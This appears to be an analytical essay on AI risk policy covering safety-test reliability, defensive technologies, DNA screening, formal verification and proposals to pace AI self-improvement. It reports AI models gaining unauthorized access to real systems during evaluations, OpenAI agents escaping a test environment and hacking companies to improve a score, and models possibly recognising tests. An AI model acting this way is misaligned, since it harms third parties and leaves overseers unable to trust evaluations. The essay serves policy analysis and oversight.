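Reward-seeking makes it harder to interpret the safety tests that companies report. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

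Failures outside the tests are informative for that reason. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the test environment had given the models internet access. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also attributes the incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in documents about earlier models, so the problems had persisted even though the company knew about them.

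Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and widespread misalignment that the company has failed to notice. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

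Outside reviewers had been examining such claims since early in the year. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report on the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed with the overall rating as a best guess. But they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

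The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but didn't, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

The reviewers accepted the low risk rating mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave much less credit to alignment training and other safeguards. That reason is more worrying than the rating itself because it will weaken as models become more capable. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic's models were not yet powerful enough to need safety methods that nobody had finished developing, so there was still time to finish those methods before building models that needed them.

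## Defensive and substitute technologies for AI

Only the developer can build safety technology into a model whose weights it keeps secret. A hospital cannot retrain OpenAI's latest model, but it can use defensive technology, such as security that makes its computers harder to break into. This protects it against every developer's models, including those of developers who ignore safety. The hospital could also choose a substitute technology, which here means a kind of AI that is less able to do harm.

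Defences against AI are easily confused with AI used for defence. A company that screens synthetic DNA orders can stop someone from carrying out a plan that a chatbot helped write, and it may need only ordinary database software to do so. A model that helps design a vaccine against a natural virus is AI used for defence, although the danger has nothing to do with AI. The two overlap in software security, where defenders use AI to find flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit with AI.

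Delaying AI leaves more time to finish defences that do not need AI, but it also delays defences that depend on the same models as the attacks. A developer who wants to release such a model early to help defenders therefore has to show that defenders will gain more from it than attackers will.

### AI attacks on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures AI models' hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, and the next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

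By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security company SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

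| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

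The test conditions made hacking easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. The missing security team matters a great deal, because real defenders would typically have had about fifteen hours to notice the intruder. Switching off the safeguards will no longer be an unrealistic advantage once somebody publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download and modify.

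Open models may soon match today's best closed ones at hacking. In AISI's 2025 tests, the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI has since found a narrower gap, which The Decoder puts at about four months. The Decoder reports that AISI sees this gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap is between four and ten months, an open model will match it between about March and September 2027. However, AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps of 2026.

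Closed models will have improved again by then. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the newer rate, the tasks become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times.

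### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A network's owner can test it with the same models before an attacker does, and few companies would find $168 expensive. Anthropic tried to give defenders this advantage through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview before similar models were generally available. The project applies differential technology development to a single model, because it affects whether defenders or attackers get access first.

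In an early update, Anthropic reported that the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human experts, mostly from six independent security companies, checked 1,752 of these more serious flaws. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical, so about 9% were false alarms and another 28% were real but less severe than the model had rated them. That is a good record for an automated search, though a person still had to check each warning.

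Fixing the flaws has been much slower. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for only 629 of them, or about 12%. The actual share may be higher, because maintainers could have fixed some flaws without telling the company. But Anthropic already saw maintainers as a major bottleneck in May, according to Help Net Security.

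Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Chismon quoted a maxim that all offensive problems are technical, whereas defensive ones are political. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a server has lost one target, but a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may endanger patients. The hospital's managers will therefore want a person to approve each change, which slows the defence.

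For much of 2026 defenders nevertheless seemed to be keeping up. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, still expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Horne also said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

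Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But none of the weaknesses involved was new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), and the agency still thought established security practices worked. Much of the most useful defensive work in late 2026 was therefore routine, such as installing existing patches.

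### Proofs that a program cannot crash

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program behaves in a stated way on every permitted input. It can rule out a whole class of flaws in advance, whereas a patch removes one flaw after somebody has found it. Testing cannot provide the same assurance for most programs because they have too many possible inputs. A ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, so a computer testing a million per second would need about 38 billion years to test them all.

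Proofs that software has particular security properties used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs share. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

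People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step and the model then has to try again, so it doesn't matter how much nonsense the model writes along the way. Someone still has to check that the statement it proved is the one that matters.

Anthropic's statements are exact but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries. Each proof shows that a program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Memory errors are particularly dangerous because attackers can sometimes use them to take control of a computer.

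The proofs also assume RISC-V chips, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards covering x86. It illustrates the difficulty with a routine that compares two pieces of text, which has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team analysed. The team proved a security property of a complete x86 program, but only for the exact processor in its own test system.

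A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break the unwritten rules of how software should work and rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect. For example, a bank's website might show a customer someone else's statement if she changes one digit in the web address. A proof that the website never crashes would still be valid despite this bug. A proof also would not stop an intruder who has a real password. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

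Attackers probably gained more than defenders from AI in 2026. Anyone with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could use it immediately, while the proofs covered only test programs on a chip that few people use. But unlike patches, proofs don't become weaker as attackers improve. If no input can crash a program, even a more capable attacker won't find one that does, whereas a network that is hard to break into today may be easy for next year's models.

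Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that formally verifying software on a large scale could end the race to patch it. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Verification could end the race only for properties that somebody has stated correctly, and only on computers that run the verified code.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends a more modest plan, which starts with widely used code of fewer than 200,000 lines and includes concrete arrangements for adopting the verified version. It also recommends work on other measures that suit larger programs and shorter deadlines. Starting with small, widely used code seems sensible, since one proof for a small library can protect the thousands of programs that use it.

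### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, defenders cannot send everyone a patch when somebody finds a new way to cause a pandemic. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes two ways AI could add to this danger. Language models such as ChatGPT could help more people do harm that only experts can do now. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins, could raise the maximum harm experts could do.

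Language models and biological design tools can multiply each other's risks. Suppose 100 people could each cause an outbreak that kills 1,000. If language models made this possible for ten times as many people, and design tools made the worst outbreak ten times as deadly, the potential harm would be 100 times as great. The increase would be this large only if the additional people could also use the design tools. Sandbrink worried that language models would let them operate those tools with instructions in plain English.

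Sandbrink's historical example is the Aum Shinrikyo cult. Its lead scientist was a trained virologist, but he apparently misunderstood something elementary about one poison and failed at a laboratory procedure despite having written instructions. An AI assistant might have helped with both. It would have been less help with manual skills such as pipetting, but it might have explained the small adjustments that experienced scientists know and rarely write down.

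There was little evidence in 2023, and Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative. In one exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour and learned a worrying amount about pandemic viruses and how to obtain them. But there was no comparison group using ordinary web searches, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had helped.

Sandbrink recommended that outside experts test powerful models, including modified versions, before release. He asked developers and policymakers to weigh the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risk that users will remove its safeguards. He also recommended that governments require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because anyone turning a biological design into an organism needs that DNA.

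When a company screens DNA orders, it usually compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches, a staff member finds out whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it before the company decides whether to fill the order. A vaccine researcher at a known institute will usually get the DNA, perhaps after some delay.

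Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a closed chatbot or an open model without safeguards. It requires cooperation from DNA companies but not from AI companies. Because screening leaves the AI model unchanged, it is a defensive technology against AI misuse. It is also a safety technology for the service that sells DNA, since it changes how that service operates.

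AI could also make screening less effective, because design tools may produce harmful molecules with sequences unlike anything in the database. Sandbrink therefore wanted screeners to predict the structure of the protein a sequence would produce and compare it with the structures of known harmful proteins. Unlike ordinary screening, that defence needs AI tools, so a general delay to AI in biology would delay it too.

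Leading DNA companies were already screening orders voluntarily in 2023 and wanted a legal minimum for everyone. An American executive order on AI that year took a first step by requiring federally funded researchers to use screened DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A May 2025 order suspending dangerous pathogen research also required officials to revise the federal screening framework. Rules that depend on federal funding have a serious gap because they don't apply to buyers without that funding, who could include terrorists.

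### How much the safeguards might help

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate the value of these measures by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for a world in which language models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

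The table gives the median expert's yearly estimates. The ten-year figures follow from them if the risk stays the same every year.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% | 3% |
| With the new AI ability | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the new AI ability, plus safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The median expert estimates that the protective measures would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds, even though nobody expects these defences to be complete.

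However, the low figure assumes that DNA screening is mandatory and that capable models stay under their developers' control, with protections against users who try to trick them. Once an equally capable open model is available, the second condition no longer holds. DNA screening would still work, which is a good reason to establish it first.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt the respondents' foresight. Most expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Experts who misjudge the timing of a technology may still judge its consequences well, but their estimates are best treated as informed opinion about the size of the risk, and as somewhat better evidence of which measures experts think would help.

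### AI that answers questions but does not act

Some researchers want to avoid building the riskiest kind of AI, by which they mainly mean general agents, which pursue a goal through a long series of their own actions. An agent with a badly chosen goal can do harm at every step, and a very capable one might resist being switched off. A system that only answers questions, or does only one kind of task, could provide many of the same benefits with less of this risk.

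*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes one such system, called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world from observations, without having goals of its own or trying to please people. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain the answers are.

The explicit uncertainty matters for safety. Suppose an agent working for a hospital proposes to delete some old files. Under one theory, with 90% probability, the files are duplicates, and under another, with 10% probability, they are the only copies of patients' records. A system that relied on the more likely theory would approve the deletion. Scientist AI would output a 10% chance of serious harm, and the hospital could set a rule to block any action with a risk above 1%.

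In this example, Scientist AI supervises an agent, one of the uses the paper proposes. The supervisor becomes part of the product and changes how the agent behaves, so it is a safety technology. Scientist AI is a substitute only when people use it instead of an agent, for example to suggest possible explanations for a disease, which human researchers then test.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. Companies have mostly built more autonomous AI instead. AISI's tests in late 2026 involved commercial models that could work for many hours without help.

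Single-purpose models already exist and are easier to assess. A model that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein doesn't make plans, so it is very unlikely to deceive its operators or escape their control. But it can still help someone do harm. The biological design tools Sandbrink described are single-purpose models, and he thought they might help people create pathogens far worse than any in nature. Using such a tool instead of a general agent lowers the risk of losing control of AI but may not lower the risk of misuse, so it may be a substitute only with respect to the first risk.

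#### Would people choose them?

A less autonomous system matches an agent best when the user only wants an answer, particularly one that is easy to check. For example, a chemist who needs the shape of a protein doesn't need a model that can send emails. Software proofs are another promising case because a model that writes them doesn't need access to the internet or anyone's accounts, and the proof checker will catch its mistakes.

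A question-answering system does much worse when the user wants a long job done. An agent can work through a 500-step job overnight, but if a question-answering system suggests each step and a person spends two minutes carrying it out, the job takes almost 17 hours of human work. Unlike the price of a solar panel, the cost of that person's time won't fall as the technology improves.

Most users will therefore want the agent, because it saves them time while other people bear much of the risk. The same problem arises with most substitutes that require extra time or money from the user. But a bank that would be liable for an agent's mistakes, or a laboratory that works with dangerous organisms, might be willing to pay someone to carry out each step.

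Even a successful substitute might not stay harmless, because a question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the best next step towards a goal, carries out that step and reports the result. Programmers had already done this with language models by 2023. Sandbrink described systems built on these models that could divide a scientific project into smaller tasks, use specialised software and give instructions to laboratory robots.

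The operator of a Scientist AI could look for this pattern of questions and refuse to answer. But if the operator published the weights, anyone could remove the restriction, as they can with other safeguards. The lower risk therefore depends partly on the operator controlling access, which a rival that copies the technology may not do.

For now, single-purpose models are more reliable substitutes for general agents than Scientist AI is. They do some jobs at least as well as a general agent would, and it takes much more work to make an agent from a weather model than from a system that can answer any question. Scientist AI may be more valuable as a supervisor of agents, since people wouldn't have to give up agents to use it that way.

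### Can defences cover every kind of attack?

The strongest doubts are about relying on defences alone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a future in which governments regulate AI lightly and society invests heavily in protective technologies, an approach called defensive acceleration. They are pessimistic about this future because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default.

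They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of its misuse as high under light regulation, but low if countries build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development) and eventually use it. These ratings are their own judgements. They admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange and might have to last for decades.

One undefended domain can make all the other defences useless if attackers can easily change their methods. Suppose there are 100 attackers, 20 for each of five kinds of attack, and society has a complete defence against four of the five. The defences stop 80 attackers if nobody changes methods, but they stop none if everyone can switch, because all 100 will use the fifth kind of attack.

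Most criminals are closer to the first case. A gang that makes money by locking companies out of their files has no use for a virus that kills people, so better software security will stop some of its crimes even if biology remains undefended. A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible might well switch to an undefended target. So might a misaligned AI system far more capable than people, which could look for whatever its opponents left unprotected. Barnett and Scher worry most about such attackers, and their objection is strongest in these cases.

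Partial defences can also work in layers. If an attacker has to get past three barriers, and each independently stops 70% of attempts, only 2.7% succeed. That would be an excellent result against fraud but a terrible one against attempts to end civilisation, where one success is too many. Barriers are rarely independent, however, and an AI model that can get past one may be better at getting past the others too.

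Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. The NCSC found that attackers were mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would have stopped many of them. Such precautions would also have stopped some of the AI models that reached real systems during tests, because those models used exposed login details. But Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it every time. After that result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

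Barnett and Scher therefore make a good case against relying on defences alone, but a much weaker case against building them. No country has the off switch they want, and an international agreement to create one could take years. Partial defences would still stop some attacks during that time.

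## How the advice for AI changes

Barnett and Scher judge AI policies mainly by whether humanity survives. Bostrom's original principle uses nearly the same test, while the restated principle lets a government start with any risk it can identify, from extinction to telephone fraud. The two principles lead to the same advice on many decisions about AI, but to different advice on some of the largest.

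### The two principles compared

| | Original principle | Restated principle |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Existential risk above all | Any specified risk, including gradual harm |
| Ranking of risks | By the chance of an existential catastrophe | No ranking, since it takes one risk at a time |
| Audience | Society as a whole | Funders, regulators and companies |
| Substitutes | No mention | One of three kinds of risk-reducing technology |
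| Force | An instruction | A principle in 2022, and later a way to find options |

Suppose a philanthropist is considering a grant for research to make chatbots less sycophantic. Sycophancy may slowly harm millions of people, but it is unlikely to end civilisation, so the original principle gives the grant a low priority. Under the restated principle, the research counts as a good safety technology. Both principles favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an engineered pandemic could kill anywhere from thousands of people to nearly everyone.

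The lack of a ranking matters when money is short. Suppose a government can afford only one of two defences against AI misuse. A fraud detector would save bank customers $500 million. Better protective equipment would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. The original principle favours the equipment. The restated principle recommends each defence against its own risk but gives no way to choose between them. The two principles agree if both options address the same risk, as when a developer compares two equally expensive ways of training a model not to deceive people.

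However, a common measure depends on the estimates behind it, and these can differ widely. Clancy found that experts' estimate of the yearly risk of civilisation ending was 140 times that of superforecasters. If the equipment's benefit were 140 times smaller, the equipment would save about 57 lives on average, and the government would have a much harder choice.

Considering the audience matters most when that audience has little power over AI. A small country's science ministry probably cannot change when superintelligence arrives, so it can do little with the original principle. Under the restated principle, the ministry is a funder and could pay for formal verification of its hospitals' software. Both principles give the American government clear advice on whether to develop ways of verifying an international AI agreement, because it has the money and influence to use them.

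Suppose a laboratory wants to use AI to design proteins. The restated principle prompts it to ask whether it could substitute a single-purpose model for a general agent and get equally good results. Bostrom's wording also allows this choice, since a safer model is a beneficial technology, but readers have to think of the substitute themselves. Both principles lead to the same advice on protecting an existing powerful model's weights from theft, because a substitute would not make a stolen copy harmless.

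The two principles differ in force when a regulator has to decide whether a company may train a much more powerful model before reliable alignment methods exist. The original principle calls for holding the model back. The 2023 revision of *Differential technology development* would make delay only one option, and the regulator might also hear from patients who hope the model will find a cure. Both principles would readily support a cheap defence that nobody opposes, such as fixing a known flaw in hospital software.

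### Should powerful AI come first?

The largest disagreement is over when AI should arrive relative to other technologies. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom favoured early superintelligence partly because it could help humanity survive nanotechnology. Sandberg's chapter *Differential technology development* extends the argument to biotechnology and nearly every other global risk. If AI arrives last, humanity has to survive the other dangerous technologies without its help and then survive AI as well, whereas AI that arrives first may deal with those other dangers if people can control it.

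Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, the other technologies together carry 8%, and a safe superintelligence would remove that 8%. The total risk is then about 17% (1 − 0.90 × 0.92) if AI comes last and 10% if it comes first. But getting AI first may mean building it in a hurry, and if haste raises the transition risk above about 17%, getting AI first is riskier than getting it last.

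*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs the risk of the transition to superintelligence against the risk of waiting. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a particular event. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and the creation of the first superintelligence is a step risk. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but the state risks accumulate in the meantime.

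McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year. If those were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

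The dangers from other new technologies are a much better reason to speed up AI. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these dangers are greater than the danger from AI, or if they are growing.

McAleese's figures support waiting more strongly than this conclusion suggests, because whether to delay by a year depends on the risk in that year. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one-point gain from alignment research. McAleese would speed up AI if waiting added more than about one point of risk a year, but even that threshold looks too low. With a 50% transition risk, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if it builds superintelligence now. If it waits a year at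 a 1% risk from other technologies, its chance still rises slightly, to 0.99 × 0.51, or 50.5%. Waiting is worthwhile until the other risks reach about 2% a year.

The two main figures are guesses, though. If a year of research lowered the transition risk by only 0.02 points, even the evenly spread risk from other technologies would be a reason to hurry. That could happen if researchers can't learn much about aligning superintelligence until they have models that resemble it. McAleese also expects the gains from research to diminish eventually, so the case for waiting a few years doesn't support waiting for centuries.

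McAleese objects to hurrying AI mainly because it leaves less time for alignment research, but the original principle suggests another way to make superintelligence arrive before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology is due in 15 years and superintelligence in 20, developers could bring superintelligence forward to year 14 and lose six years of alignment research, or governments could delay nanotechnology until year 21 and lose none. The second plan is better if anyone can carry it out, but McAleese acknowledges that the necessary coordination may be difficult.

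By 2026 AI and biology were also becoming hard to separate. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Speeding up AI to get ahead of engineered viruses would therefore speed up the viruses' arrival too. The argument for developing AI first is stronger for dangers that AI does not accelerate, but there may be few such dangers.

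A funder who follows the restated principle can easily overlook the question of when to develop superintelligence, given all the risks. The principle favors developing it early if the named risk is nanotechnology weapons, because it might help defend against them, but late if the named risk is losing control of AI, because it increases that risk. Each answer is right for its own risk, but somebody has to combine them, and a method that considers one risk at a time provides no way to do that.

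Sandberg's chapter uses the restated principle, but he still raises the question when he discusses risks that threaten humanity as a whole. The possible loss from these risks is much the same whichever technology causes it, so there is a common measure again. He doesn't settle the question, and he warns that there may be risks that even a superintelligence cannot handle, or that its existence would create.

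### Should companies slow the automation of AI research?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The evidence is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Fist and Khan note that an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

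In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

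The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Its reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that the world may need to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight".

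Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed legislation would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

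#### How much time a wait would buy

Two groups of researchers quickly estimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which studies the future of AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used a model from the AI Futures Project, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

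| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
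| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. On these estimates, the 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

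In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85.

#### What the original principle would ask

Under the original principle, the decision depends on whether a wait lowers the total chance of an existential catastrophe. If a year of alignment research is worth one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, then 126 days are worth about 0.35 points. (The true figure could be considerably higher, since researchers in 2026 have better models to study and to help them.)

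Waiting could also let a less careful rival get ahead. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example in which superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing extinction if one country builds it and a 60% chance if a rival does. With those numbers, the 0.35-point gain would disappear if the wait made the rival about 3.5 percentage points more likely to win. A country with a comfortable lead should therefore accept the wait, and one with a narrow lead should first try to get its rival to wait too.

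Under the original principle, someone who accepts these figures has no reason to stop at 60 days. Companies should wait another year if doing so would remove more risk than it added. Lifland reasons in much the same way, arguing that it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small.

#### What the restated principle would ask

The restated principle is more useful for deciding what to do with the extra time. A government using it would name each risk, list the protective technologies that could reduce it, and find out which of those technologies would benefit from a few more months.

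Amodei's proposal suits this approach because it restricts only one use of a model. Anthropic's commitment, which Häggström quotes, rules out research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Other people could still use the new model to look for flaws in software, and alignment researchers could study it before it influenced its successor. A 60-day wait might therefore delay the danger without delaying the defence, which a general delay to AI often fails to do.

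Security work has already benefited from a delay. The Straits Times reports that postponing the next model let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Open-source software would be much harder to fix in the same time, because its maintainers already have a long backlog of reported flaws and need more people as well as more time.

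Some defences, such as new vaccines, take far longer to develop than the wait would last, and passing and enforcing a law on DNA screening could also take that long. Governments should start on these now, whether or not anyone slows AI. The same is true of alignment if Lifland is right that it needs many years. A wait of a few months would at least let outside evaluators test each new model before it helped build the next.

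Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend something very similar. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If slowing that research became necessary, they would encourage companies to move people and computing power into making models safer, strengthening society's defences, and spreading useful applications of AI. They suggest developing better defences against biological attacks and using AI to patch open-source code.

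A list of useful projects can make a short delay look better than it is. A company could fix thousands of security flaws during a 14-day wait and still not know whether its model was aligned. Applying the original principle would reveal that problem, because it means considering how much total risk remains.

### Objections to slowing down

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is much too short for the slowdown that safety requires. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed, he would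 have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that each side's best choice in the AI race may depend on what the other does. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if you win the race and 60% if your rival does, but only 10% if both sides go slowly. You have good reason to race if your rival does, but if your rival goes slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few advantages could be worth that. Because each side then wants to match the other, a credible promise to slow down can change the outcome. This works only if both governments believe the danger is real, since a government that dismisses it will race regardless.

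Slowing down could also concentrate power, since a body strong enough to stop everyone else from developing AI might abuse its position. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious objections to international restraint. Racing has a similar danger. Fist and Khan observe that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and faster progress would widen the gap between those models and the ones available to everyone else.

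Another objection is that computer chips continue to improve during a delay. Once the delay ended, many more groups might be able to afford a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. McAleese therefore suggests slowing hardware progress as well, though he admits that chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. The problem is far more serious for a ten-year pause than for a 60-day wait.

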